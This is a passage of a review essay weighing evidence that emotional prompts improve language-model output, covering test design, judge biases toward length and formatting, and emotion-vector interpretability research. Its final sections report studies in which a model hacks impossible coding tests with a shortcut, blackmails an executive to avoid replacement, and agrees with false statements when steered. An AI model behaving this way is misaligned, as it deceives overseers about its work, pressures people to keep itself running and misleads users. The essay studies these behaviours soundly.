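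The results with worked examples are harder to dismiss. With human-written prompts, the average gain ranged from 0.1 points for Vicuna to 4.1 for BLOOM. These gains are averaged over all the stimuli, so they can't come from choosing the best one. But a neutral sentence in the same place might also have produced a gain, and Li and colleagues didn't test one.

### Whether the best stimulus stays the best

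Defenders of EmotionPrompt can reasonably answer the complaint about selection by saying that users can select too. Someone with a thousand customer emails to sort can try eleven sentences on a labelled sample and keep the one that works best. For that person the max row is more relevant than the avg row, and it doesn't matter why the sentence works, but the gain also has to hold for the emails outside the sample.

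*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns against using the same labelled sample both to choose a prompt and to report how well it performs. The reported score is too optimistic because the chosen prompt is partly the one that happened to suit that sample. People may overlook this problem because the model doesn't learn from the sample. The remedy is to set some labelled examples aside and score only the final choice on them.

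*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers searched a bank of neutral phrases for ones that would change a model's verdicts on logic problems. One selected prefix was "island compass mark. silver ribbon knot. calm compass needle." It changed 8.7% of the answers on the problems used for the search and none on new ones. Across eight searches, the selected phrases changed up to 12.5% of the answers on the search problems and none on the new ones. The search was for changed answers, not improved ones, and the percentages suggest that each search used only about two dozen problems. Still, the results show that an effect found by trying many phrases can disappear on new problems.

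Which ordinary prompt scores best often depends on the sample of questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of questions for each test. Between two and five different prompts came first across the five samples. In the worst case with 200 questions, a Mistral model on the general-knowledge test MMLU, a different prompt came first on each sample. The full rankings agreed much better than the top places did, because poor prompts were easy to identify and good ones were nearly tied. A small trial can probably show a user which sentences to avoid, but it is less reliable for finding the best one.

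Du and colleagues also chose a prompt using four of the samples and tested it on the fifth. This is the right kind of test, but they compared two methods of choosing a prompt and didn't report how much either gained over a typical one.

A convincing test of EmotionPrompt would choose the best emotional stimulus for each model on half of the questions, score it on the other half, and do the same with eleven neutral sentences. If the emotional winner beat the original prompt on the second half, users would have a good reason to try several stimuli. If it also beat the neutral winner, the case that emotion helps would be much stronger. A sentence for everyday use would also have to work on kinds of tasks that were not used to choose it. Discouragingly, the career sentence's success on Instruction Induction did not carry over to BIG-Bench.

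### Instructions inside the emotional sentences

Even a gain that held up on new questions might come from the instructions in some of the stimuli rather than their emotional content. "You'd better be sure" is an instruction to take care, phrased as a mild threat. The long combined stimulus includes a request for reasons, which can help a model even without the mention of a career.

Li and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA allow a rough comparison, because they list every stimulus separately. These are the figures for ChatGPT.

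| Addition to the prompt | True answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 53% |
| Request for a confidence score | 61% | 94% |
| "Are you sure?" | 87% | 67% |
| "Are you sure that's your final answer?", with the suggestion to look again | 87% | 62% |
| "This is very important to my career" | 83% | 66% |
| Four different encouragements with no request to check | 81% each | 66% to 68% |

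The two sentences that question the model's answer led to more true answers than the others did. This fits the idea that much of the gain comes from the instruction. The request for a confidence score, which expresses no feeling, changed the results more than any plea did, improving one measure and worsening the other.

Instructions to check can't be the whole explanation, because the four encouragements also raised the share of true answers by six points, each to 81%. They are respectively about obstacles and success, goals, pride in one's work, and moving forward a step at a time. Perhaps encouragement helps whatever its wording. It is equally possible that any additional sentence would have given 81%, and without results for a neutral sentence there is no way to tell.

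Li and colleagues support the emotional explanation by showing that words such as "confidence" and "success" strongly influenced the output of their smallest model, Flan-T5-Large. But they did not compare the influence of these words with that of the words in a neutral sentence.

### Control prompts that separate feeling from wording

A control prompt matches the emotional one in length and position but has no emotional content. To also separate the effect of emotion from that of instructions, researchers can add two short sentences to every question and vary each independently. The accuracies here are invented.

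| First sentence | Followed by "The weather is mild this week." | Followed by "Check your answer before replying." |
|---|---|---|
| "I am typing this at my desk." | 70% | 74% |
| "This means the world to me." | 71% | 75% |

In this example, emotion adds one point and the instruction adds four. Someone who compared only the bottom-right prompt with a bare question might credit emotion with all five. A real experiment would need many sentences of each kind, because any single sentence, such as "I am typing this at my desk", could be an unusually good or bad one.

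Most experiments on emotional cues, including the paraphrase test by Zhao and colleagues, lack such a comparison. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, used a much better design to test whether a sad story sways decisions that should follow fixed rules. In one scenario, a model acts as a loan officer and must refuse anyone with a credit score below 680, and the applicant's score is 672. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds an irrelevant passage, for example about a botanical garden, that is within 10% of the story's length. The model should refuse the loan in both cases. In a third version, the score is 700 and the model should approve the loan. This positive control checks that the model can change its decision when the facts change.

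Across eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the emotional story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passage, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +1.4. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), and the changes went in both directions almost equally often. The whole margin lies within three points of zero, a range Chun and Elkins treat as too small to matter in practice. This is stronger evidence that the story had no meaningful effect than the lack of a significant difference would be.

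One weakness of the experiment is that all the pairs come from variants of only nine scenarios. In two of these, both about students' grade appeals, the models responded correctly to changed evidence only about half the time, so they may not have understood the rules well. The main prompts also included a warning that the story was inadmissible, although there was no significant effect in further tests without it either. Finally, extra effort can't help much when a rule has a clear threshold, so the experiment is better evidence about whether pity can sway a decision than about whether encouragement can improve difficult work.

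It would also be useful to run exactly the same prompt twice and count how many answers change. *The Paradox of Robustness* used random sampling, so some of the 2.9% would have changed even with identical wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test in its method for detecting changes in a model, along with positive controls and limits, set in advance, on what counts as a negligible effect.

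### How many questions a test needs

Even with good control prompts, a test needs enough questions to detect the cue's effect. The number depends on how often the cue changes a result from right to wrong or wrong to right. Most questions come out the same with or without the cue, so they provide no evidence about its effect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions. For right-or-wrong answers, with one attempt at each version of the prompt, it reduces to approximately:

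n ≈ 7.84 × d / δ²

Here n is the number of questions, d is the share of questions whose result changes, and δ is the difference in accuracy the researchers want to detect. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of finding one when there is none.

Suppose an encouraging sentence changes the result on 10% of questions (d = 0.10), correcting six answers in every hundred and spoiling four, so accuracy rises by two points (δ = 0.02). Then n is about 1,960. With that many questions, researchers would expect about 118 corrected answers and 78 spoiled ones. With 50 questions they would expect three and two, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance.

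The requirement rises steeply as the effect shrinks:

| True gain in accuracy | Questions needed if 10% of results change | Questions needed if 3% change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 310 | not possible |
| 2 points | about 1,960 | about 590 |
| 1 point | about 7,840 | about 2,350 |
| 0.33 points | about 72,000 | about 21,600 |

A cue that changes 3% of results can't raise accuracy by five points. The last row is the average gain from EmotionPrompt without worked examples. Instruction Induction has fewer than 2,400 questions, so a test of one stimulus on one model could not detect a gain of that size. Such a test could only just detect the two-point gain with examples.

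Researchers who try eleven stimuli need still more questions, because they have eleven chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by eleven, which raises the number of questions needed in the two-point example from 1,960 to about 3,400.

Asking each question repeatedly reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but the questions are still a small sample of all those that people might ask. For a test of 198 questions, the number the Wharton team used, Miller calculates that the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer to each question and 7.5 points with ten. These figures depend on his assumptions about how difficult the questions are. A test of that length could miss a useful gain of three or four points, so the Wharton team's failure to find an overall benefit from "please" doesn't rule one out.

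## Whether answers to open-ended and research tasks get better or only longer and warmer

Researchers can't score a literature review, a project plan or an analysis of survey data by counting right and wrong answers, so they rely on judges to rate its quality. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a review of research on sleep and memory. One answer describes five papers in 400 words and concludes that the evidence is mixed. Another describes the same five papers in 900 words, with headings, a firm conclusion and a kind word about the student's thesis. The longer answer looks like more work, and a judge who doesn't know the papers can't easily tell that the extra 500 words add nothing. If an emotional cue makes a model write the longer answer, the score may rise even though the research is no better.

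### What judges reward

Models now do much of this scoring, because human judges are slow and expensive. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five model judges on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. In others, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one. Zero means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

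| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favored formatted answers. Two people who looked at 30 of the same pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The check was small, but it suggests that the models were rewarding more than readability. The preference for length varied much more between judges, which is inconsistent with the paper's listed claim that all five prefer concise answers. All five preferred a complete answer to one that Soumik had cut short in at least 88% of cases.

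The result of an experiment on emotional cues could therefore depend on which model judges the answers. If a plea about the user's career only made a model add bullet points, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably score the answers higher, while GPT-4o would score them about the same.

A judge can be right most of the time and still rely on length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a simple way to measure this:

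length bias = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when the correct answer is shorter

A judge that picks the correct answer 85% of the time when it is longer and 55% when it is shorter has a length bias of 30 percentage points. If the correct answer is usually the longer one, the judge's overall accuracy will still look respectable. The paper is mainly about a related weakness in models that judge answers about pictures, which tend to choose the more informative answer over the correct one. These models were more than 65% accurate on a test where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. A literature review with three invented references would also look more informative than one without them.

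An answer's tone can also affect its score. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites earlier findings that model judges favour an authoritative tone and fluent style even when these are unrelated to the facts. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a preference for positive or negative sentiment among known biases.

Reward models, which developers use in preference training, have similar faults. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), even state-of-the-art reward models can favour phrasing typical of particular model families over better writing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier attempts to stop reward models from favouring length. These attempts made the models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

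Human votes on model answers are strongly linked to length and more weakly to tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 analysis by LMArena (now Arena), estimates how each feature of an answer relates to its chance of winning a vote. Length has a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. The coefficients are only roughly comparable, because length is a quantity and tone is a category. The link with length may also exist simply because better answers are longer. Tone is hard to separate from substance too. The analysis's example of a "very negative" answer is a correct reply to a nonsense question, and the reply states that Egypt never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge.

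Older results from the same website support this. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined about 50,000 comparisons, in which the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the others 160. When LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the website, adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini dropped and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But people don't always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of votes that conflict with a preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers.

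People seem to favor emoji in answers less than some models do. LMArena found a coefficient of −0.004, practically zero, for the number of emoji. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that GPT-4 preferred answers with emoji and that people did not. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024), emoji mostly went with higher human ratings for empathy, but the link was statistically significant only for the broken heart.

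### EmotionPrompt's human study

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 30 questions twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an emotional one. Ten questions came from TruthfulQA, fifteen were meant to provoke biased answers on subjects such as marriage and disability, and five asked for poems or summaries. The 106 participants, nearly all of them students in their early twenties, scored both answers from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. The emotional prompts raised the scores by 10.9% on average and failed on only two questions.

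The scales favour longer and warmer answers, because full marks for performance require illustrative examples and high marks for responsibility require humanitarian concern. These may improve an answer about disability, but they wouldn't make a data analysis more accurate. The truthfulness scores depend on what the participants knew about subjects such as law, finance and biology. All 106 participants scored the same pairs of answers, so the large number of participants doesn't make up for having only 30 questions.

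Li and colleagues report no control for length. They print eleven of the answer pairs, nine as successes and two as failures. The answer to the emotional prompt is longer in all nine successes. The table gives approximate word counts for eight of the eleven pairs.

| Request | Ordinary prompt | Emotional prompt | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people with AIDS deserve sympathy | 75 | 245 | success |
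| Whether women should handle garbage sorting | 55 | 115 | success |
| Whether marriage will disappear | 55 | 90 | success |
| Whether Western culture is individualist and Chinese culture family-oriented | 100 | 150 | success |
| A poem in the style of Tagore | 230 | 245 | success |
| A 100-word summary of a novel | 85 | 95 | success |
| What happens if you eat watermelon seeds | 65 | 70 | failure |
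| How people view homosexuality | 180 | 115 | failure |

These are chosen examples, so the other 19 pairs may differ. Still, a reader judging only by length would have agreed with the participants on most of these examples.

Some of the extra words come from instructions in the stimuli. The long answer about AIDS includes a confidence score and five numbered reasons, both required by the combined stimulus. The confidence score could also have helped participants recognise which answers came from the emotional prompts.

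In other answers, GPT-4 worked the stimulus into the subject. Its emotional poem about the moon mentions the poet's career three times. The answer about garbage sorting goes on to discuss obstacles, growth and personal success, much like the stimulus about overcoming obstacles. The comparison of cultures is an odd choice as a success, because the emotional answer as printed describes Western culture twice and never says what Chinese culture is like. (That may be a copying error in the paper.)

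The emotional answer to the watermelon question is more confident than the ordinary one, calling the seeds "completely safe" rather than "generally safe". Li and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "You'd better be sure" may lead the model to use more definite language to remove doubt. Participants preferred the more cautious answer here, so people don't always favor the more confident one. In a literature review, though, it would be a serious mistake to write that a treatment works when the evidence only suggests that it might, and a reader who hadn't checked the sources could easily mistake the overstatement for clarity.

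### Praise, anger and blame while revising a text

*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment with 200 people in the United States who supervise others at work. Each participant asked GPT-4o to write a public statement of about 400 words for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints. They then asked for improvements twice, either in a neutral tone or while expressing praise, anger or blame. Praise meant encouraging the model to feel proud of its answers, and blame meant telling it to feel ashamed. Four raters scored how much the statement improved, from 1 (no improvement) to 5 (substantial improvement).

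| Tone of the requests | Average improvement | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | – |
| Blame | 3.32 | +0.48, not significant |
| Anger | 3.53 | +0.69, significant |
| Praise | 3.70 | +0.86, significant |

This is better evidence than EmotionPrompt's human study, because the neutral group also asked the model to improve its work. Bernays and colleagues found no significant difference in answer length between the groups and conclude that the raters were responding to quality.

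That conclusion about length is weaker than it sounds. They give no average lengths, and they limited each session to 800 tokens for prompts and answers together. A 400-word statement takes more than 500 tokens, so the limit would leave little room for answers to differ in length, or even for one full revision. They adjusted the ratings for prompt length, among other factors, but mention no adjustment for answer length.

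The raters didn't know the hypotheses or which tone each participant had been assigned. But they checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion, so they apparently read the prompts. Someone who has just read warm praise or an angry complaint may expect a bigger change in the next version.

The participants wrote their own requests, which may have differed in more than emotion. A person pretending to be angry probably says what is wrong with the statement, while a person trying to stay neutral might type only "Please improve this." Raters thought answers improved less when the prompts were more emotionally bland, but those prompts may also have contained less useful criticism. To isolate the effect of emotion, Bernays and colleagues would have needed to give every group the same criticisms and vary only the feeling. They also excluded 64 people, nearly a third of the sample,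 who had not asked for the required statement.

Whether warmth improves an answer also depends on the task. A public apology for a dangerous toy should sound concerned, so a warmer version may be better, but warmth would not improve a table of regression results.

In a second task, participants asked whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might cost 200 jobs. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer stressed the public's interests and the company's. Overall differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In individual comparisons with neutral requests, answers to angry requests stressed the public's interests less (2.65 compared with 3.36), and answers to blaming requests stressed the company's less (1.08 compared with 1.78). The abstract instead links anger to less emphasis on the company and blame to more on the public. The company scores after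 blame also vary more than is possible on a scale from 1 to 5 with an average of 1.08, so GPT-4o must have given some scores outside the scale. These results are too weak to conclude that anger or blame changes a model's moral advice.

### Scores from software

Mehta and colleagues measured the quality of responses with software, which avoided relying on human taste. Their collection of prompts, PLUM, covers five kinds of politeness or rudeness in English, Hindi and Spanish, with 100 prompts for each kind in each language. They sent all 1,500 prompts to five models with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, which produced 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses. People checked the prompts but did not score the responses.

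The software gave each response eight scores between 0 and 1 and averaged them. Some of the scores measure less than their names suggest. "Coherence" is the similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences, so an answer that repeats itself can score very well. "Clarity" is the share of sentences that another program classifies as grammatical. "Depth" measures how varied the words are in meaning. Readability depends on the length of words and sentences, and conciseness on the number of distinct ideas per token. The other scores measure how well the response fits the prompt and the earlier conversation, and whether it contains toxic language. None of the eight measures factual accuracy, so a fluent, inoffensive but false account of quantum physics could get a high score.

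The headline gain of up to 11% for politeness matches the gap between Llama 3's average score in English after a polite conversation (0.639) and after a rude one (0.578), so it doesn't seem to come from the request itself. The results look different when grouped by the wording of the request. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from Mehta and colleagues' scores for each.

| Wording of the request | English | Hindi | Spanish |
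|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Apologetic and indirect | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Rude and challenging | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Plain command | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

In English, plain commands scored highest and friendly requests lowest, though the differences between the five wordings were not statistically significant. Answers did score significantly higher after polite earlier conversation than after rude conversation. In Spanish, both rude wordings scored significantly higher than friendly ones. In Hindi, none of the differences were significant.

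Mehta and colleagues relate the Spanish result to a culture of direct, expressive communication. That could be right, but a higher score could mean either that an answer is more useful or that its sentences happen to suit the software. The scores show that tone can change the text of an answer, especially in Spanish, but not whether a reader would learn more from it.

### Whether emotional cues make answers longer

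EmotionPrompt's printed examples suggest that emotional stimuli make answers longer, but results from other experiments are inconsistent. Mehta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sato in which polite prompts drew more detailed answers and direct prompts drew more focused ones. They also note that in the simulated cooking conversations, users who tried to be engaging got longer answers with less information for their length. This pattern is worrying because a judge may reward the length and overlook the lower density of information.

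HEART's emotional feedback raised one model's token count and lowered another's. Output length probably depends on the model, the task and any instructions in the emotional sentence. Kumar and Dobariya's rude opening, for example, included an order to leave out extra text. Researchers therefore need to measure length in each experiment.

### Evidence on research work

EmotionPrompt's human study, *How Human Is AI?* and PLUM don't test research work, because their tasks can all be done in a few paragraphs without finding a source or opening a dataset. A researcher needs the model to cite papers that exist, choose a suitable analysis, flag data that look wrong and keep working when the first attempt fails. An emotional cue might make the model more persistent without improving any single step, or it might make the final report sound more certain.

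HEART's programming test comes closer to a long research task, but its problems were short and self-contained. Programmers who encourage their coding agents on long jobs offer only anecdotes. None of this evidence compares an emotional prompt with a matched neutral one on a long research task whose result can be checked.

Measuring how useful an answer is to its reader would also help. In *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*, Gozzi and Fallucchi designed a study in which students take a comprehension test with help from a chatbot that sounds joyful, angry, fearful or flat. They would compare the students' test scores as well as their opinions of the chatbot, which could show whether a pleasant answer helps people understand or only pleases them. When they published in 2025, they had built the chatbots but not yet run the study. The experiment they did complete used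 only tasks with set answers.

### An experiment with checkable research tasks

A better test would mix open-ended writing with parts that anyone can check. Suppose the model receives 60 papers and a dataset, and has to report on whether a sleep programme improved pupils' exam results. Before the experiment, the researchers would prepare several checks:

- They record what each paper found, so that they can tell whether a citation supports the sentence it is attached to.
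- They calculate the main results themselves and compare them with the model's numbers.
- They plant errors for the model to find, such as duplicated rows, a retracted paper or a column of minutes labelled as hours.
- They include a mistaken belief in every prompt, such as "I'm fairly sure the programme helped girls more than boys", and record how often the report endorses it.

Each task would come in four versions. The added sentences below all have eleven words.

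| Version | Sentence added to the task |
|---|---|
| Neutral | none |
| Emotional | "This matters so much to me, and I believe in you." |
| Neutral filler | "I am writing this at my desk on a Tuesday afternoon." |
| Request to check | "Before you reply, check every citation and recalculate every number yourself." |

The researchers would need many sentences of each kind and enough tasks to detect a small effect. For long jobs, they should also record how often the model stops before finishing, because Lindsey's experience suggests that encouragement may help most with getting the model to finish.

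People who know the subject would then score the reports, alongside model judges from several companies. Both groups would see the task without the added sentence or the user's mistaken belief, because a user's feelings can affect a judge's scores. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a test in which ratings of identical content changed depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. An assistant would also remove greetings, words of comfort and confidence scores from the reports, and count them separately.

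The hardest part is comparing quality at equal length. The researchers could ask for 600 words every time, but then they wouldn't learn whether the emotional sentence makes reports longer. Another option is to measure how much the judges reward length alone. The researchers would pad some reports to twice their length without adding content, much as Soumik tested pairs of short and expanded answers. Suppose this raises the average score by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. The correction is then:

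score at equal length = judged score − 1.3 × log₂(length ÷ length with the neutral prompt)

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so a report twice as long loses 1.3 points and one of the same length loses nothing. The correction removes the reward for padding. A report that is longer because it covers more evidence can still score higher, provided the judges value that evidence more than padding. The researchers should publish both the corrected and uncorrected scores, in case the correction is too strong or too weak.

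These results are invented:

| Outcome | Neutral | Emotional | Neutral filler | Request to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 42% | 44% | 43% | 58% |
| Citations that support the claim | 81% | 80% | 81% | 88% |
| Numbers reproduced correctly | 70% | 71% | 70% | 76% |
| Reports left unfinished | 12% | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| Average length in words | 620 | 810 | 640 | 700 |
| Judged quality out of 10 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
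| Judged quality at equal length | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| User's mistaken belief endorsed | 18% | 27% | 19% | 12% |

The fall in unfinished reports from 12% to 8% is better evidence that emotional cues improve the work than the gain in judged quality. Neutral filler had no such effect, and nobody has to judge whether a report exists. The highest judged quality in the table was 0.7 points above the neutral prompt, but only 0.2 points of that gain remained at equal length. Encouragement could therefore be worth using for long jobs that a model tends to abandon, though it did little for the content.

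The first three rows fit the view that emotional prompts barely change correctness. The emotional prompt changed each result by no more than two percentage points, and the filler changed them about as little. The request to check the work had a much larger effect, so the tasks were not too hard or too easy for a prompt to make a difference.

The last row would support the view that emotional cues make a model more agreeable. The model endorsed the user's mistaken belief in 27% of reports with the emotional sentence and 19% with the filler. The judges never saw the user's belief, so they couldn't penalise the model for agreeing with it, and a longer, more polished report might have made the mistake more convincing. A researcher who received such a report could spend months following up a difference between girls and boys that isn't in the data.

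The case for emotional cues would be much stronger if the emotional sentence raised the share of planted errors found to 55% while the share with the filler stayed at 43%, because the judges' preference for length or warmth could not explain that gain.

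## Whether emotion represented inside the model affects its work

Besides scoring and rating models' answers, researchers have looked at what happens inside a model when a prompt contains emotion. People who believe in emotional cues can use the results to argue that a cue activates a pattern inside the model that corresponds to an emotion, and that this pattern changes the model's work. There is evidence for each step, but it comes from separate experiments, and none of them shows an ordinary encouraging sentence activating such a pattern and improving the answer as a result.

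### Early attempts to look inside

EmotionPrompt made the first attempt to answer this question, using a gradient analysis that singled out "confidence" and "success" as influential words in Flan-T5-Large. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. This measures only the size of each word's influence. A word with a large influence can make the answer worse, and its influence can come from something unrelated to feeling, such as its position in the prompt.

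Some of the same researchers then developed a method called EmotionDecode, described in *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They averaged Llama 2 13B's numerical representations of all their encouraging sentences and converted the average back into text, which produced gibberish, including a string that began "llamadoagneVerprise". They report that adding these strings to ordinary prompts raised scores, even when they used the strings from Llama 2 on GPT-4. Strings made from upsetting sentences, such as "Your friend Bob is sick", lowered scores. They concluded that models have a "reward area" and a "punishment area", and compared the effect of the encouraging strings to that of dopamine, a chemical that the brain releases when a person receives or expects a reward.

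Averaging the sentences preserves whatever they have in common. They all encourage the model, but they also address it in a similar style, and several include instructions to take care. Li and colleagues put neutral sentences through the same procedure as a useful control, but neutral sentences differ from encouraging ones in more than emotion. The effect is also hard to attribute to encouragement when no person could read the string as encouraging. The comparison with dopamine is only an analogy, since the model receives no reward in these experiments. The researchers call their account one possible explanation and say that AI models don't have emotions.

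### How Anthropic found its emotion vectors

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to one emotion concept. A model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. In the 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found these directions in five steps:

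1. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. They read a sample to check that the stories contained the right emotion.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
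4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This removed what the stories had in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.
5. They ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the main ways in which its activity varied, and removed those components from the vectors.

The real lists are very long, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activity is (2, 6, 4) for sad stories, (2, 3, 1) for calm ones and (5, 3, 4) for angry ones. The average of the three is (3, 4, 3), and subtracting it from the sad average leaves (−1, 2, 1). If the third number varies in neutral text, perhaps with sentence length, the researchers set it to zero, which makes the "sad" vector (−1, 2, 0).

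To measure how active this vector is at a token, they multiply the activity there by the vector, number by number, and add up the results. Activity of (3, 5, 9) gives a reading of 7, while (4, 3, 9) gives 2. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to the activity while the model runs, then see how its behaviour changes. Steering turns (3, 5, 9) into (2, 7, 9). It can show that a vector affects behaviour, whereas a reading shows only that the vector is active when the behaviour occurs.

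The subtraction makes these vectors much better evidence about emotion than EmotionDecode's averages. Similar emotions had similar vectors. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion is and, to a lesser extent, how intense it is, and both patterns matched people's ratings of emotions fairly well. Anthropic treats this as a check on the method rather than a surprising discovery, because a much simpler program that represents word meanings might produce a similar arrangement.

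### The Tylenol test

Stories about sad people contain words such as "tears", so a vector made from them might respond to vocabulary rather than to the situation. To test this, Anthropic's researchers used messages that differed only in a number. In one, the user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X ranging from 500 to 16,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector less active, even though the message contained no frightening words at any dose.

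A second version shows more clearly that the "terrified" vector responded to the danger rather than the user's mood. The user sounds delighted, saying they feel great, all their pain is gone, and they would like help getting more Tylenol. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with one of 8,000. In the early layers, the vector's activity did not clearly differ between the doses. In the later layers, which combine the number with the rest of the message, the vector was more active at the higher dose.

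This doesn't mean that Claude was afraid for the user. Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, and stresses that the findings don't show whether a model feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscience writer Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" with saying that a laptop has "memory". The laptop stores and retrieves a picture, but nobody supposes that it experiences remembering. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the strongest current evidence as evidence of emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

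### What steering did to preferences

Anthropic's researchers first tested whether the vectors affect which tasks the model chooses. They listed 64 activities, presented them in pairs and recorded which option, A or B, the model gave a higher probability. From the 4,032 comparisons they calculated each activity's score under Elo, a rating system, best known from chess, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

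They then steered the model while it processed half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that leads another by d points wins with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two activities with equal scores each win half the time. If one gains 212 points, it wins 77% of the time, and if it instead loses 303, it wins 15%. These are large effects, though steering didn't make all activities equally attractive. Formatting tables would still score only about 1586 after an average "blissful" boost, far below the score for being trusted with something important.

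The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The vectors that were most active on popular activities before any steering also tended to raise scores most when added (correlation 0.85). This is strong evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices. But the experiment measured only whether the model chose a task, such as formatting a table, and not how well it did the task. It would take a separate test to find out whether models work harder at tasks they like, as people often do.

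### Cheating and flattery

The coding experiment is closer to ordinary work. Anthropic's researchers gave the model programming tasks with requirements that it could not meet honestly. In one task, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on lists without it.

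The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. In steering experiments on a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model's text filled with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", the model cheated just as much, but its text sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so its tone was not a reliable warning.

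This result is awkward for defenders of EmotionPrompt. If a plea such as "my career depends on this" activates "desperate", these experiments suggest it would lead to more corner-cutting, at least on a task that the model can't complete honestly. Counting only the passed tests would make the cheating look like an improvement. Reassurance looks more promising because it might activate "calm" instead.

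Desperation may not always be harmful. The Transmitter describes a case in which the "desperate" vector became active when Claude had used much of its token budget, and the model wrote that it needed to be efficient. Rust sees this as a useful adjustment. However, the researchers observed the vector in that example but did not steer it, so the model might have economised without it.

A stronger push also doesn't simply produce more of the same behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. It blackmailed him 22% of the time without steering. A moderate amount of "angry" raised that rate, but with a large amount the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. (The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.)

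Anthropic also lists sycophancy among the behaviours that the vectors influence. Activating the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors led the model to agree with inaccurate statements, according to The Transmitter. Suppressing the positive vectors reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher, according to a summary of the study in *The Geometry of Yes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. These results fit the view that emotional cues make a model more agreeable, whatever part preference training plays.

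"Calm" therefore reduced cheating but increased flattery. If a user managed to activate it, the model might cheat less when writing code but be more likely to flatter them about their business plan.

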